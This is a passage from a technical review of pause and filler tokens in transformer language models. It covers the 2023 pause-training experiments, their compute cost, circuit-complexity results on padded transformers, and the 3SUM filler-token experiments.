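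That conclusion relies on the model with pauses only in pretraining being a fair measure of what pause-pretraining does for the representations, which it may not entirely be. This model was pretrained with pauses at about one position in ten, then fine-tuned and run without any, and the change could have lowered its scores. Its results were unusually erratic on two tasks, with a spread of 7.5 on Natural Questions (1.2 for the baseline) and 5.1 on LAMBADA (1.7 for the baseline). If the missing pauses did harm this model, the interaction would partly measure the benefit of keeping the data format consistent.

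That can hardly be the full explanation for SQuAD. The model with pauses only in pretraining scored two points above the baseline, so the missing pauses would have had to cancel out an improvement of well over ten points. The format was not very consistent for the model with pauses in both stages either, since random insertion in pretraining almost never produces the unbroken runs of 10 or 50 pauses used in fine-tuning.

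Before any fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues also tested the pause-pretrained model with pauses, and they report gains on tasks such as GSM8K and HellaSwag. If those gains are real, pretraining alone taught the model to make some use of pauses. The researchers note that the accuracies were quite low, so the gains are weak evidence.

### The smaller model

With pauses in both stages, the 130M model beat its baseline on six of the nine tasks. Its CommonSenseQA score rose by up to 8 points, about as much as the larger model's. It also improved clearly on LAMBADA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions, and minimally on PhysicalIQA. Accuracy on GSM8K was too low to be meaningful, so Goyal and colleagues compared Rouge-1 scores instead and found a gain of 3 points.

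SQuAD, which had by far the largest gain in the larger model, did not improve at all in the smaller one. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that a small network might benefit more from extra computation. They conjectured that it lacks the capacity to do enough different things with the extra positions.

The two SQuAD experiments differed in the amount of fine-tuning as well as in model size. The 1B model was fine-tuned on 2.56 million examples, counting repeats, and the 130M model on 640,000, a quarter as many. The smaller model may have needed more fine-tuning before pauses helped on this task. Fine-tuning both models on the same number of examples could separate the effect of model size from the effect of fine-tuning.

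The gain on CommonSenseQA is less than half the gain on SQuAD, but it is more dependable because it appeared in two models of very different sizes, each pretrained separately.

### How reliable the comparison is

The standard deviations cover only part of the uncertainty. Goyal and colleagues state that the randomness between runs comes only from fine-tuning, so they appear to have pretrained each model once. Two networks of the same design can differ after pretraining because of the order of the data or the random starting values of the parameters. Any such difference would affect all five runs in the same direction, so the standard deviations would not reflect it.

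Luck in pretraining could easily account for differences of a point or two between the ordinary and the pause-pretrained model, but it is a less convincing explanation for the SQuAD gain. A lucky pretraining run should have helped with or without pauses in fine-tuning, yet without them the pause-pretrained model scored only 2.0 points above the baseline. Adding pauses in fine-tuning raised its score from 38.4 to 55.9, and both sets of fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained network. For luck to explain that increase, this network would have to be unusually good at using pauses. Nobody can rule that out from a single network, and the only other pause-pretrained network in the paper, the 130M one, showed no SQuAD gain.

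Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size only for the baseline, which put the model with pauses in both stages at a disadvantage. The model with pauses only in fine-tuning was equally disadvantaged, because it had to learn a new token from scratch with settings chosen for a model that had no new token to learn. Its poor results could therefore reflect the settings as much as the lack of pause-pretraining, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

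In fine-tuning on SQuAD, with 50 pauses per example, this model processed 128 million pause tokens and saw each question more than twenty times, but it gained only 3.8 points. Fine-tuning on other tasks was much shorter. CommonSenseQA used 64,000 examples, or 640,000 pause tokens at ten per example. PhysicalIQA used 19,200 examples and a learning rate one hundredth of SQuAD's, and HellaSwag used 16,000 examples and a rate one twentieth of SQuAD's. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model much about pauses. The flat HellaSwag result may therefore reflect the brief fine-tuning more than whether extra positions can help with that task.

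The model with pauses also had two chances to beat the baseline, because the paper's main comparison uses the higher of its scores with ten and 50 pauses. If both pause counts were equally good on GSM8K, picking the higher mean would still add about 0.2 points on average. That is trivial next to the SQuAD gain but a fifth of the reported GSM8K gain. The count of eight improved tasks out of nine does not depend on this choice, because the same eight improve with either pause count. Some of these improvements are very small, such as 0.1 points on WebQuestions with ten pauses and 0.2 on GSM8K with 50.

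With the better number of pause tokens for each task, the gains on GSM8K and WebQuestions are about two standard errors, and the gains on the other six tasks are more than three. The claim that pauses in both stages help on a majority of these tasks is therefore reasonably well supported, at least for this pair of pretrained networks. The claim about what happens without pause-pretraining is harder to defend for all the tasks, because it compares small gains with even smaller ones.

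The standard 1B model's low scores also left a lot of room for improvement, and pauses might be correcting mistakes that a stronger model would not make. The model matched the reference answer on little more than a third of SQuAD questions, although the answer was always in the prompt, and it solved 7.5 percent of the GSM8K problems. It scored 26.9 on CommonSenseQA, where guessing at random among the original dataset's five options per question would score 20.

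Exact match makes the SQuAD gain harder to interpret. An answer with one extra word scores zero, so a model could gain many points by learning where to stop, without getting better at finding the right part of the passage. F1 would help to distinguish these two improvements, but Goyal and colleagues report only exact match for SQuAD. They did use F1 for CoQA, which also asks questions about a passage, and the gain there was just 1.7 points. This might mean that part of the SQuAD gain comes from placing the start and end of answers more accurately, but it might equally reflect the amount of fine-tuning, since CoQA had only 56,000 examples.

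### Later tests of parts of the design

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with all four conditions, probably in part because of the cost. A repeat requires pretraining at least two models from scratch, and Goyal and colleagues name the expense of pause-pretraining as the most important limitation of their method. Later papers have instead used pauses as a baseline for their own methods, usually in one stage of training.

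*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) proposes CoCoMix, a method that inserts vectors representing concepts among the model's hidden vectors during pretraining, and compares it with inserting a learnable pause token. CoCoMix did consistently better, which the paper takes as a sign that the inserted concepts carry useful information. This suggests that an extra position helps more when it carries content. The paper does not test combinations of pauses in pretraining and fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

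*Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* (2025) tested pauses in fine-tuning only, adding 16 pause tokens after the question in two Llama models with ordinary pretraining. It compared them with its own learned tokens, using the same number of parameters for both. On GSM8K, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 12.3 with pauses and 14.0 with the paper's tokens, and the model with 8 billion scored 49.8 and 55.3. The pause tokens also did worse on the paper's other two tasks. These results fit the idea that plain pauses are not the best use of extra positions in an ordinary pretrained model, which can gain more from other added tokens. But the paper had no pause-pretrained Llama for comparison.

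## How many pauses, where, and at what cost

If a model has learned to compute at pause positions, its accuracy should depend on how many pauses it gets and where they are. Goyal and colleagues varied both for the 1B model. They also changed the number of pauses after fine-tuning, replaced the pauses with full stops, and estimated how much computation the extra positions require.

### The number of pauses in fine-tuning

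The best number of pauses varied by task. In the model with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, going from 10 to 50 pauses raised the SQuAD score from 51.7 to 55.9 and the Natural Questions score from 24.9 to 26.9, but lowered CommonSenseQA from 34.8 to 32.3 and GSM8K from 8.5 to 7.7. The GSM8K change is about two standard errors and the others are each more than three, so the added pauses did affect the network's output. A finer sweep also typically showed a best number for each task.

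Goyal and colleagues suggest that beyond some threshold, pauses overwhelm the attention mechanism. Attention is divided among all positions, so pauses can reduce the share that goes to the prompt. If all positions received equal weight, ten pauses after a 100-token prompt would take 9 percent of the attention and 50 would take a third. A network can give surplus pauses less weight, but only if it is trained to do so.

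They also suggest that extra positions might help with reading comprehension because the model could use them to attend to different parts of the passage, and a later layer could combine the results. The model did better on SQuAD with 50 pauses, which fits this idea. But the CoQA score rose by only 0.3 even though CoQA also supplies a passage, and the model also did better with 50 pauses on Natural Questions, which has no passage.

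The amount of fine-tuning may explain the pattern better. SQuAD and Natural Questions, the two tasks where 50 pauses clearly worked best, each used more than a million fine-tuning examples, counting repeats. No other task used more than 320,000. A model may need more training to learn to use 50 pauses than to use ten, so the best number may partly depend on the amount of fine-tuning.

When pauses were used only in fine-tuning, going from 10 to 50 also raised the SQuAD score, from 36.6 to 40.2, and lowered the GSM8K score, from 6.9 to 6.5. Pause-pretraining therefore did not cause the opposite effects on the two tasks.

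For comparison, *Think Fast* (2026) shows results from models that make no use of extra positions. It gave recent commercial models between 10 and 1,000 filler tokens, written as a count up from 1, and found practically no effect at any length when it combined its benchmark results.

### Before or after the prompt

Goyal and colleagues normally put the pauses after the prompt. For six tasks, they also tried putting them in front.

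| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only, before prompt | Fine-tuning only, after prompt | Both stages, before prompt | Both stages, after prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 35.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.1 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
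| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

When pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, putting them after the prompt worked at least as well as putting them before it on every task, but the difference was large only on SQuAD. Pauses after the prompt raised the SQuAD score by 19.5 points, compared with 7.6 for pauses before it. On CommonSenseQA, the gains were 7.9 and 7.6 points.

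Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. Goyal and colleagues count equal numbers of wins and losses, but for pauses placed in front, their table shows two wins (GSM8K and CommonSenseQA), three losses and a tie. The loss on Natural Questions was only 0.2 points.

With two-way attention, a pause had access to the full question whether it came before or after the question. Goyal and colleagues conclude that pause-pretraining biases where the model can readily use pauses. The causal mask in pretraining could produce this bias, because it let each pause draw only on the text before it. A model trained this way would more easily use pauses after the question, and would have to learn during fine-tuning that a pause can also draw on the text that follows.

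The two layouts also differ in where the model starts its answer. It starts from a pause when the pauses come last, and from the last token of the question when they come first. This could account for some of the SQuAD difference, and could help explain why placement made a 5.2-point difference on SQuAD even without pause-pretraining.

Ordinary decoder-only models keep the causal mask at inference, so filler tokens placed before a question cannot attend to it. Consistent with this, *Reading Between the Dots* found that filler improved accuracy on its tasks when placed between the question and the answer, but not when placed before the question.

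### Changing the number after fine-tuning

Goyal and colleagues also changed the number of pauses at inference only. This is a hard test because a model fine-tuned with ten pauses has never had to start an answer after five, and could have produced nonsense.

The model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning lost accuracy only gradually when the number of pauses at inference differed from the ten used in fine-tuning. Its accuracy held up with 5 to 25 pauses, and with five it still beat the baseline. Using more pauses than in fine-tuning only lowered accuracy. Models fine-tuned with 50 pauses also degraded gradually, except on GSM8K, where accuracy dropped. The model with pauses only in fine-tuning was even less sensitive to the number of pauses at inference.

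Removing the pauses altogether had a much larger effect. The model pretrained and fine-tuned with pauses performed reasonably with as few as two, but its performance collapsed with none. Without pauses, every pause-fine-tuned model did worse than a model that had ordinary fine-tuning.

The collapse may have happened because the model had learned to do part of its computation at the pauses, and lost that computation when they were removed. This would explain why the model with pauses only in fine-tuning, which had gained little from them, was less sensitive to their removal.

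The other reading is that the model had come to depend on a familiar input format. In fine-tuning, every answer directly followed a pause, so the pause may have become the signal to start answering. This would explain why two pauses were enough, since they give the same signal as ten with only a fifth of the extra width. It also makes the gradual decline less surprising, because the last of five pauses is much like the last of ten, apart from its position code.

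If a model collapses when its extra tokens are removed, that is poor evidence that it used them for useful computation. Burtsev and colleagues' translation model also collapsed without its memory tokens, even though training with them had improved its score by less than a point.

On SQuAD, the main comparison helps to separate the effect of computation at the pauses from the effect of changing the format. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the same pause-pretrained network without pauses, and it scored 38.4. The network can therefore reach that score with no extra positions, so if removing the pauses after fine-tuning takes the score below 38.4, the change of format must be responsible for the shortfall. The rise from 38.4 to 55.9 with pause fine-tuning is better evidence of computation at the pauses, because each model was tested in the format it had been fine-tuned on.

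Even that rise may have another cause, because pauses also mark the boundary between question and answer. Fine-tuning the network with a single pause would test this, since one pause marks the boundary while adding almost no width. The further gain from 10 to 50 pauses suggests that the marker is not the whole explanation, because both versions mark the boundary.

A more direct control would keep all ten pauses and change what the network stores there. While the model processes one question, researchers could replace the hidden vectors at the first nine pauses with those from another question, leaving the tenth alone so that the answer still starts normally. If accuracy fell, the model was using information about the question stored at those positions, but if it stayed the same, the nine pauses were contributing little beyond a familiar format. Goyal and colleagues left the mechanism to future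 work.

### Full stops, and pauses before fine-tuning

Adding full stops at inference did not improve the standard model, so extra positions are not enough by themselves. But this result doesn't show which part of pause training matters, because the standard model lacked the special token, the fine-tuning with it and the pretraining with it. Fine-tuning a standard model with full stops would show whether a new token has any advantage over an ordinary one.

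The choice of symbol does affect models that have had no such training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) compared six kinds of filler on two sets of multiple-choice questions. SmolLM, a small language model, did best with full stops on general-knowledge questions and with line breaks on science questions. More than 64 padding tokens, which normally fill out short sequences, severely harmed every model except an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has no dedicated padding token and uses its end-of-text token instead. Some of the reported gains may be luck, because the best of six symbols at several lengths will often beat a single baseline by chance. But the harm from padding tokens shows that a filler token's existing role can matter as much as the extra computation it allows.

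Pauses improved the pause-pretrained model's performance even before fine-tuning. These gains are weak evidence, but they are relevant to the question of format because the model had not yet learned that answers follow a block of pauses. It had still learned to predict real words straight after pauses throughout pretraining. The gain on HellaSwag is hard to interpret because pauses made no difference on that task after fine-tuning.

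### What ten pauses cost

Goyal and colleagues estimated the cost of pauses by counting the multiplications needed to process a prompt. For a prompt of n tokens and a model with L layers and vectors of length h, their formula simplifies to

cost = L × (12nh² + 2n²h).

The first term covers the work done separately at each position: the query, key and value, the output of attention, and the feedforward network. The second covers the comparisons between positions and the weighted sums of values. In the 1B model, L is 24 and h is 2,048. With a 100-token prompt, the first term is 5.03 billion multiplications per layer and the second is 0.04 billion, so the amount of computation depends almost entirely on the number of positions.

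The 100-token prompt takes 121.8 billion multiplications over 24 layers. Ten pauses raise this by about 10 percent, to 134.1 billion. Each layer takes 5.07 billion, so the extra 12.3 billion equals about 2.4 layers, enough to add two whole ones. As a rule of thumb, adding p pauses to an n-token prompt takes as much computation as adding pL/n layers to an L-layer model. With 24 layers, ten pauses take as much computation as about half a layer for a 500-token prompt, but twelve layers for a 20-token question.

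Pauses and extra layers differ more in the time they take, because the model processes pauses in parallel but runs layers one after another. If the hardware has capacity to spare, ten pauses add almost no delay, whereas two extra layers lengthen every pass through the network by about 8 percent. The extra layers also add much more computation per answer token than the pauses, which only require each token to attend to ten more positions.

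Goyal and colleagues base this point about time on the architecture and report no measured delays. On a server with no spare capacity, 10 percent more computation means fewer prompts processed per second. Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, add that ordinary pause tokens take up room in the context and in the model's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions. Pauses inserted while the model is writing can also add generation steps.

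From these estimates, Goyal and colleagues conclude that pauses use computation more efficiently than a larger network does. Two more layers would add about 100 million parameters, an increase of 7 or 8 percent, which they round up to 10. They argue that an increase this small would not normally raise the SQuAD score as much as ten pauses did. They cite a gain of 18 percent, but the actual gain was 15.3 points, which barely weakens their argument.

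They make a similar argument about attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within each layer. They calculate that the same computation would allow three more heads, which would add only 48 million parameters. That figure appears to cover a single layer, and it assumes heads 32 times wider than the model's own. With heads of the actual size, the same computation would allow about nine more per layer, or 113 million parameters across the network. This is close to the figure for two extra layers, so the error does not weaken the argument much.

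A bigger weakness is that Goyal and colleagues did not train a larger model for comparison. They rely on a general expectation about how performance grows with size, which is more convincing for some tasks than for others. An 8 percent larger model would be unlikely to gain 15.3 points on SQuAD or 7.9 on CommonSenseQA, but it might well match the 1.0-point gain on GSM8K. On HellaSwag, the pauses added computation without improving performance.

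The argument is also weaker for 50 pauses, which produced the best SQuAD score. With a 100-token prompt, they add as much computation as twelve more layers would. A 36-layer model would have about 1.95 billion parameters, and it is much less obvious that the 24-layer model with pauses would beat it. Going from 10 to 50 pauses adds 4.2 points on SQuAD but takes as much extra computation as nearly ten layers.

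Comparing models at equal computation can reverse a result. Langford and colleagues tested a related method that gives each prediction extra computation without adding a position. It lowered a 1B model's loss by 0.028 compared with an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. They estimate that an ordinary model given the same training computation would have had a loss 0.006 lower than the modified model's. A similar test of the 2023 claim would pretrain and fine-tune 26-layer and 36-layer models without pauses and compare them with the 24-layer model using 10 and 50 pauses, respectively.

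## What extra positions can compute in principle

A pause token carries no information, so any benefit must come from what the network computes at its position. Several groups have worked out what a transformer with the best possible weights could do with extra positions.

### Six sums at four positions

An appendix to Goyal and colleagues' 2023 paper contains a short theorem about two-stage tasks. The first stage independently applies an operation such as addition to each of N pairs of input tokens. The second combines the N results into one answer.

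Suppose the input is the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the task is to add every pair and multiply the sums. The six sums are 8, 5, 10, 7, 12 and 9, and their product is 302,400. A two-layer transformer could compute the sums in its first layer and the product in its second. But if each position can compute only one sum per layer, four positions produce only four sums. Two pause tokens would add two more positions, one of which could add 5 and 7 and the other 2 and 7.

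In general, the theorem limits a two-layer model with L input tokens to L such operations, and adding N − L pauses raises the limit to N. Pauses help only up to some number of operations K, because the attention parameters must specify which two tokens each position fetches. Goyal and colleagues assume that this takes about 2K log K parameters. By that count, the 16.8 million attention parameters in one layer of their 1B model could specify several hundred thousand operations, far more than a short prompt has positions for. They call this surplus untapped capacity.

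The theorem assumes that each hidden vector holds the value of just one token, along with its position, and that each position performs either one pairwise operation or the final aggregation in each layer. The conclusion then follows almost directly from counting, since L positions can perform only L operations per layer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends mainly on these assumptions, and present the theorem as a way of identifying when pauses could help.

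Goyal and colleagues limit each position to one operation per layer because a position needs two attention heads to fetch two numbers, so more operations would need more heads. But their 1B model has 32 heads per layer, so by the same reasoning one position could fetch the numbers for 16 sums. The example would then need no pauses if the feedforward network could do several additions at once. Goyal and colleagues also note that a deeper model could spread the operations over successive layers if a vector could hold several results. Four positions could then compute the six sums in two layers without pauses, so adding pauses would only save one layer.

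The theorem also assumes that every position can attend to any two tokens, as in two-way attention. Under a causal mask, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first cannot compute a sum of two numbers. The four input positions could then produce only three of the six sums, so the model would need at least three pauses.

Even under the theorem's assumptions, a few pauses add little capacity. Ten pauses after a 100-token prompt raise the limit from 100 operations to 110, but adding every pair of 100 numbers takes 4,950. Goyal and colleagues also describe a multiple-choice question in which the model compares every choice with every piece of evidence. Five choices and twelve pieces of evidence require 60 comparisons. In the theorem, each choice and each piece of evidence is a single token, but in ordinary text each would take several, so the prompt would probably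 already have more than 60 positions.

### Circuits as a measure of computing power

Later work drops the limit of one operation per position and compares transformers with Boolean circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a transformer is more like a fixed-depth circuit than a machine that reads one symbol at a time, because it has a fixed stack of parallel layers.

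A Boolean circuit takes n bits as input, passes them through a network of gates and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

Theorists sort problems into classes according to the circuits that can solve them:

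- **AC⁰** contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth that stays fixed as n grows and a size that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.
- **TC⁰** has the same limits on depth and size but also allows threshold gates, which test whether the number of 1s among their inputs exceeds a set value.

Threshold gates let a circuit count, which makes TC⁰ strictly larger than AC⁰. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity for strings of every length, but two layers of threshold gates can. For the string 1011, the first layer tests whether there are at least one, two, three and four 1s, and outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these values. The result, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, means that the number of 1s is odd.

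The complexity class a transformer resembles depends on its numerical precision. Counting to a thousand takes about ten bits and counting to a million takes about twenty, so the bits required grow with the logarithm of the input length. A model with a fixed number of bits can't count over long inputs, which limits it to AC⁰, while a model with logarithmic precision, meaning its bits grow at this rate, can count and so can go beyond AC⁰.

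### Filler tokens and nested quantifiers

Pfau and colleagues used this framework in 2024 to set an upper limit on what filler tokens can do. Earlier work had shown that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer with logarithmic precision. Adding polynomially many filler tokens makes the circuit larger, but its size remains polynomial. For example, if simulating m positions took m³ gates, adding n² filler tokens to n input tokens would raise the gate count from n³ to roughly n⁶. The depth doesn't change, so the model stays within TC⁰.

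Filler tokens therefore cannot help with problems outside TC⁰. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that these include deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve that problem.

Pfau and colleagues argued that filler tokens could still help within TC⁰, on problems with several nested quantifiers ("there is" or "for all"). For example, checking whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero involves three quantifiers, one for each number. A list of n numbers has on the order of n³ combinations of three, but one attention layer compares only pairs of positions, of which there are about n². With k nested quantifiers, a model could use nᵏ filler tokens and assign one combination to each.

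This problem can also be solved with fewer filler tokens, about n². At each one, the model adds a pair of numbers, and the next layer checks whether any third number cancels the sum. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers with suitable examples, and these models solved the problem with filler but failed on longer lists without it. Their 2024 paper did not prove that a model without filler must fail, and it left open whether filler could let a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰.

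Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens, or padding, can solve exactly the problems in a version of TC⁰ where a simple rule generates the circuit for every input length. Formulas with "there is", "for all" and "for most pairs" can express all of these problems. The proof assigns one padding token to each combination of values that a formula's variables can take.

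Take the question of whether every letter in the string ABAC appears at least twice. In logical terms, for every position i there must be a different position j with the same letter. With four letters, there are 16 combinations of i and j, and so 16 padding tokens. The model can evaluate the formula in three steps:

1. Each padding token checks its own pair. Only (1, 3) and (3, 1) pass, because the letter A appears in both positions.
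2. Each token averages the results of the four tokens with the same i. The average is 1/4 for positions 1 and 3, and 0 for positions 2 and 4. Any average above 1/8 means that a match exists.
3. Each token averages those answers over all four values of i. "For all" requires an average above 7/8, but the result is 1/2, so the answer is no.

A formula with three variables would need 64 padding tokens for this string, and each extra level of nesting requires another layer. The method works for any such formula but can use far more tokens than necessary. An ordinary transformer with two-way attention could answer the question about ABAC without padding, because attention at each position could check the other positions for a matching letter.

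Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention in which each head attends only to the positions with the highest score and weights them equally. Ordinary attention can approximate this for any given length, but the approximation breaks down as inputs get longer.

They also show that padding can make up for the causal mask. In a decoder-only model, only the last input token can attend to the whole input. If n padding tokens follow an n-token input, they can process the input again, with each padding token attending to all of it. One such block of padding per layer reproduces the computation of a model with two-way attention. For a 100-token prompt and 24 layers, this would take 2,400 padding tokens.

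### Proving that pauses add power

To prove that pauses make a transformer more powerful, one must also show that it cannot solve some of the same problems without them. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gave the first such proof, for transformers of fixed depth whose vector size grows with the logarithm of the input length.

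They first showed that with constant precision and polynomially many pauses, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. Their construction assigns one pause to each gate of a circuit and one to each wire between gates. Two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. In the first, each wire's position copies the value at the wire's source, and in the second, each gate's position combines the values on its incoming wires.

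A circuit could test whether at least two of four bits are 1 by using six AND gates, one per pair, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. It has 7 gates and 18 wires, so the construction needs 25 pauses and four transformer layers. All 25 pauses can have the same embedding because, in this proof, the position codes contain part of the program: they specify which gate or wire each pause represents.

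London and Kanade then compared this model with one that has no pauses. A circuit whose size grows as some fixed power of the input length can simulate the model without pauses. But whatever that power is, AC⁰ contains problems that require larger circuits. The model with pauses can therefore solve some problems that the model without them cannot.

This proof covers the non-uniform case, where the weights and position codes can be completely different for each input length and no procedure has to generate them. London and Kanade also studied the uniform case, where a program with very little memory must be able to generate them. Their proof of a strict gain in the uniform case compares models of the same fixed depth and allows quasi-polynomially many pauses, a number that grows faster than any polynomial. For example, 2 to the power (log₂ n)² is about 19 trillion for a 100-token input.

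With logarithmic precision, polynomially many pauses allow the model to solve every problem in TC⁰, which matches Merrill and Sabharwal's result. But London and Kanade could not prove that a model without pauses cannot solve them all.

| Precision | With polynomially many pauses | Without pauses | Strict gain proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All of AC⁰ | Only part of AC⁰ in the non-uniform case | Yes, in the non-uniform case |
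| Logarithmic | All of TC⁰ | Within TC⁰, possibly all of it | No |

A strict gain is hard to prove in the logarithmic case because the proof must show that some TC⁰ problem needs larger circuits than those that can simulate a transformer without pauses. Circuit theory has long lacked bounds this strong. Attention alone gives the simulating circuits about n² wires, and the best known general lower bounds for TC⁰ are smaller than that.

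The logarithmic-precision case, which lacks a proof, is arguably closer to ordinary language models. London and Kanade note that standard 32-bit numbers almost always provide at least logarithmic precision for realistic input lengths. Constant precision better describes heavily quantised models, which store numbers in only eight or four bits to save memory. If the weights have low precision but the hidden vectors keep more bits, the model can still reach TC⁰, provided its feedforward layers can compute exact thresholds.

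There are good reasons to expect a strict gain from padding with logarithmic precision too. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that without padding, a model's computation grows as a fixed power of the input length, while TC⁰ allows any power. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that, for this reason, models without padding cannot solve everything in AC⁰ or TC⁰ unless their size grows quickly with the input. It also proves that the results with padding depend little on the type of attention or the length of the hidden vectors, as long as the vectors have enough bits to tell positions apart. At a fixed depth, precision determines whether padded models correspond to AC⁰ or TC⁰.

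### The parity experiment

London and Kanade also tested whether pauses help a small transformer learn parity. They used full precision because training heavily quantised models was unstable, so the experiment covers the case where they had not proved a strict gain.

The experiment compared a causal model without pauses, a causal model with as many pauses as input bits, and a model with two-way attention and no pauses. Each had two layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden vectors of 32 numbers. For each of seven input lengths from 20 to 300 bits, each model was trained on 500,000 random strings, and its test accuracy was averaged over three runs.

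No version performed better than chance at any length when trained only on the final answer. London and Kanade therefore added hints, which are extra labels that the model had to predict at intermediate positions. In the pause model, the label at the j-th pause indicated whether the string contained at least j 1s, which the first layer of the threshold circuit also computes. The two-way model had the same labels at its input positions. The causal model without pauses could not compute these counts before the end of the string, so its label at each bit was the parity of the bits up to that point.

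Even with hints, the accuracy of the causal model without pauses fell to chance by the time the strings reached 100 bits. The two-way model was almost perfect until they reached 200 bits, and the causal model with pauses did better still. London and Kanade suggest that pauses helped by providing positions that can attend to the whole input and separate space for intermediate results.

The two causal models are hard to compare because they differed in their hints as well as their number of positions. The running parity may have been a harder or less useful target. The two-way model is a better comparison for the pause model because both learned from the same kind of label, and this comparison supports the idea that separate workspace helps. The two-way model's results also show that a two-layer transformer can compute parity at moderate lengths without pauses, so its failures on longer strings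 may reflect difficulty in learning rather than a limit on what it can represent.

Unlike in the 2023 experiments, training also told the model what to compute at each pause.

### From possible weights to learned ones

All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, and London and Kanade state that they have no theoretical results on whether training can find them. In their construction, the weights and position codes specify an entire circuit in advance. A real model would have to learn something equivalent, usually without labels for the intermediate results.

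The circuit theorems also involve far more pauses than the 10 or 50 in the 2023 experiments. For a 100-token prompt, n² pauses would be 10,000 and n³ would be a million. London and Kanade write that useful computation may require orders of magnitude more pauses than input tokens. The theorems depend only on how the number of positions grows with input length, so adding a fixed number such as 50 doesn't change the results. Svete and colleagues add that existing constructions don't establish the minimum padding a specific problem requires. The theorems therefore don't show whether ten pauses would help.

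Expressive power also cannot explain why pause-pretraining mattered in the 2023 experiments. The 1B models with and without pause-pretraining could represent exactly the same functions when given the same number of pauses at inference, so the large gap between their SQuAD scores has to come from the weights that training produced.

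## Why training may not find a use for extra positions

Researchers have offered several explanations for why pause tokens had so little effect in 2023 experiments when they were introduced only in fine-tuning. More than one may be true, but they lead to different predictions that later experiments can help check.

Goyal and colleagues conjectured that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards "quick" computation. Throughout 200 billion tokens of ordinary text, the model must predict the next token as soon as it reads the last one. Fine-tuning with pauses then starts from a network that already does all its computation at the real tokens and can answer fairly well while ignoring the pauses. If this is the obstacle, a network trained from scratch on a task with extra positions should learn to use them more easily.

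Fine-tuning may also provide too little training. Each SQuAD answer is only a few tokens long, so few loss terms train the model to use the pauses, whereas a pause in pretraining can help to predict every real token after it. If so, the gain from pauses should grow with more fine-tuning. The 2023 scores give this idea little support, since pauses added 0.7 points on Natural Questions after fine-tuning on more than a million examples and 2.1 on LAMBADA after at most 320,000. Differences between the tasks could be hiding the effect, though.

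When training finds no use for the extra positions, Vennam and colleagues blame the single embedding that all copies of the pause token share. The copies appear in different contexts and may need to do different things, so the gradients reaching the embedding could conflict and cancel out. If so, separate embeddings should help, and sharing one should also hurt pause-pretraining.

Pfau and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the training data. Extra positions can only do work that splits into parallel parts, and questions paired with only their answers don't show a model how to split the work. If they are right, even a network trained from scratch on millions of questions and answers would fail to use extra positions, but it would succeed if the data also included suitable worked solutions.

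### Three items that add up to zero

Pfau and colleagues tested their explanation by training a Llama-style transformer from random weights. The model had 34 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads. For filler, they used a row of dots between the problem and the answer.

In their main task, 3SUM, the model reads a list of items, each a short string of digits. It must decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit. Each digit is added separately and only the last digit of the result counts, so 7 + 3 gives 0. Take the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One way to solve it is to add every pair and look for the item that would bring the sum to zero:

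| Pair | Sum | Item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 00. The six sums don't depend on each other, so a model could compute them at six separate dots in one layer and check for the missing items in the next.

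The researchers trained a model on ten million problems, half with dots before the answer and half with the pair sums written out. They made five passes through this set and then tested the model on problems with dots. For comparison, they trained models to answer immediately, with no dots or written sums, for 25 passes.

Models with and without filler both learned the task when the lists had six items of three digits each. As the lists grew, the models without filler fell behind. At twelve items they scored 66 percent, which Pfau and colleagues call near-random, while the models with filler still scored 100 percent. Longer items had a similar effect. With eight items, a gap appeared only when each item had at least six digits, but with ten items, three digits were enough.

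Pfau and colleagues take the failure without filler as evidence that the network could not represent a solution. They mention a rough theoretical estimate that a transformer with only 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items, but dismiss it as far too loose. Without a proof, suitable weights may exist that training couldn't find.

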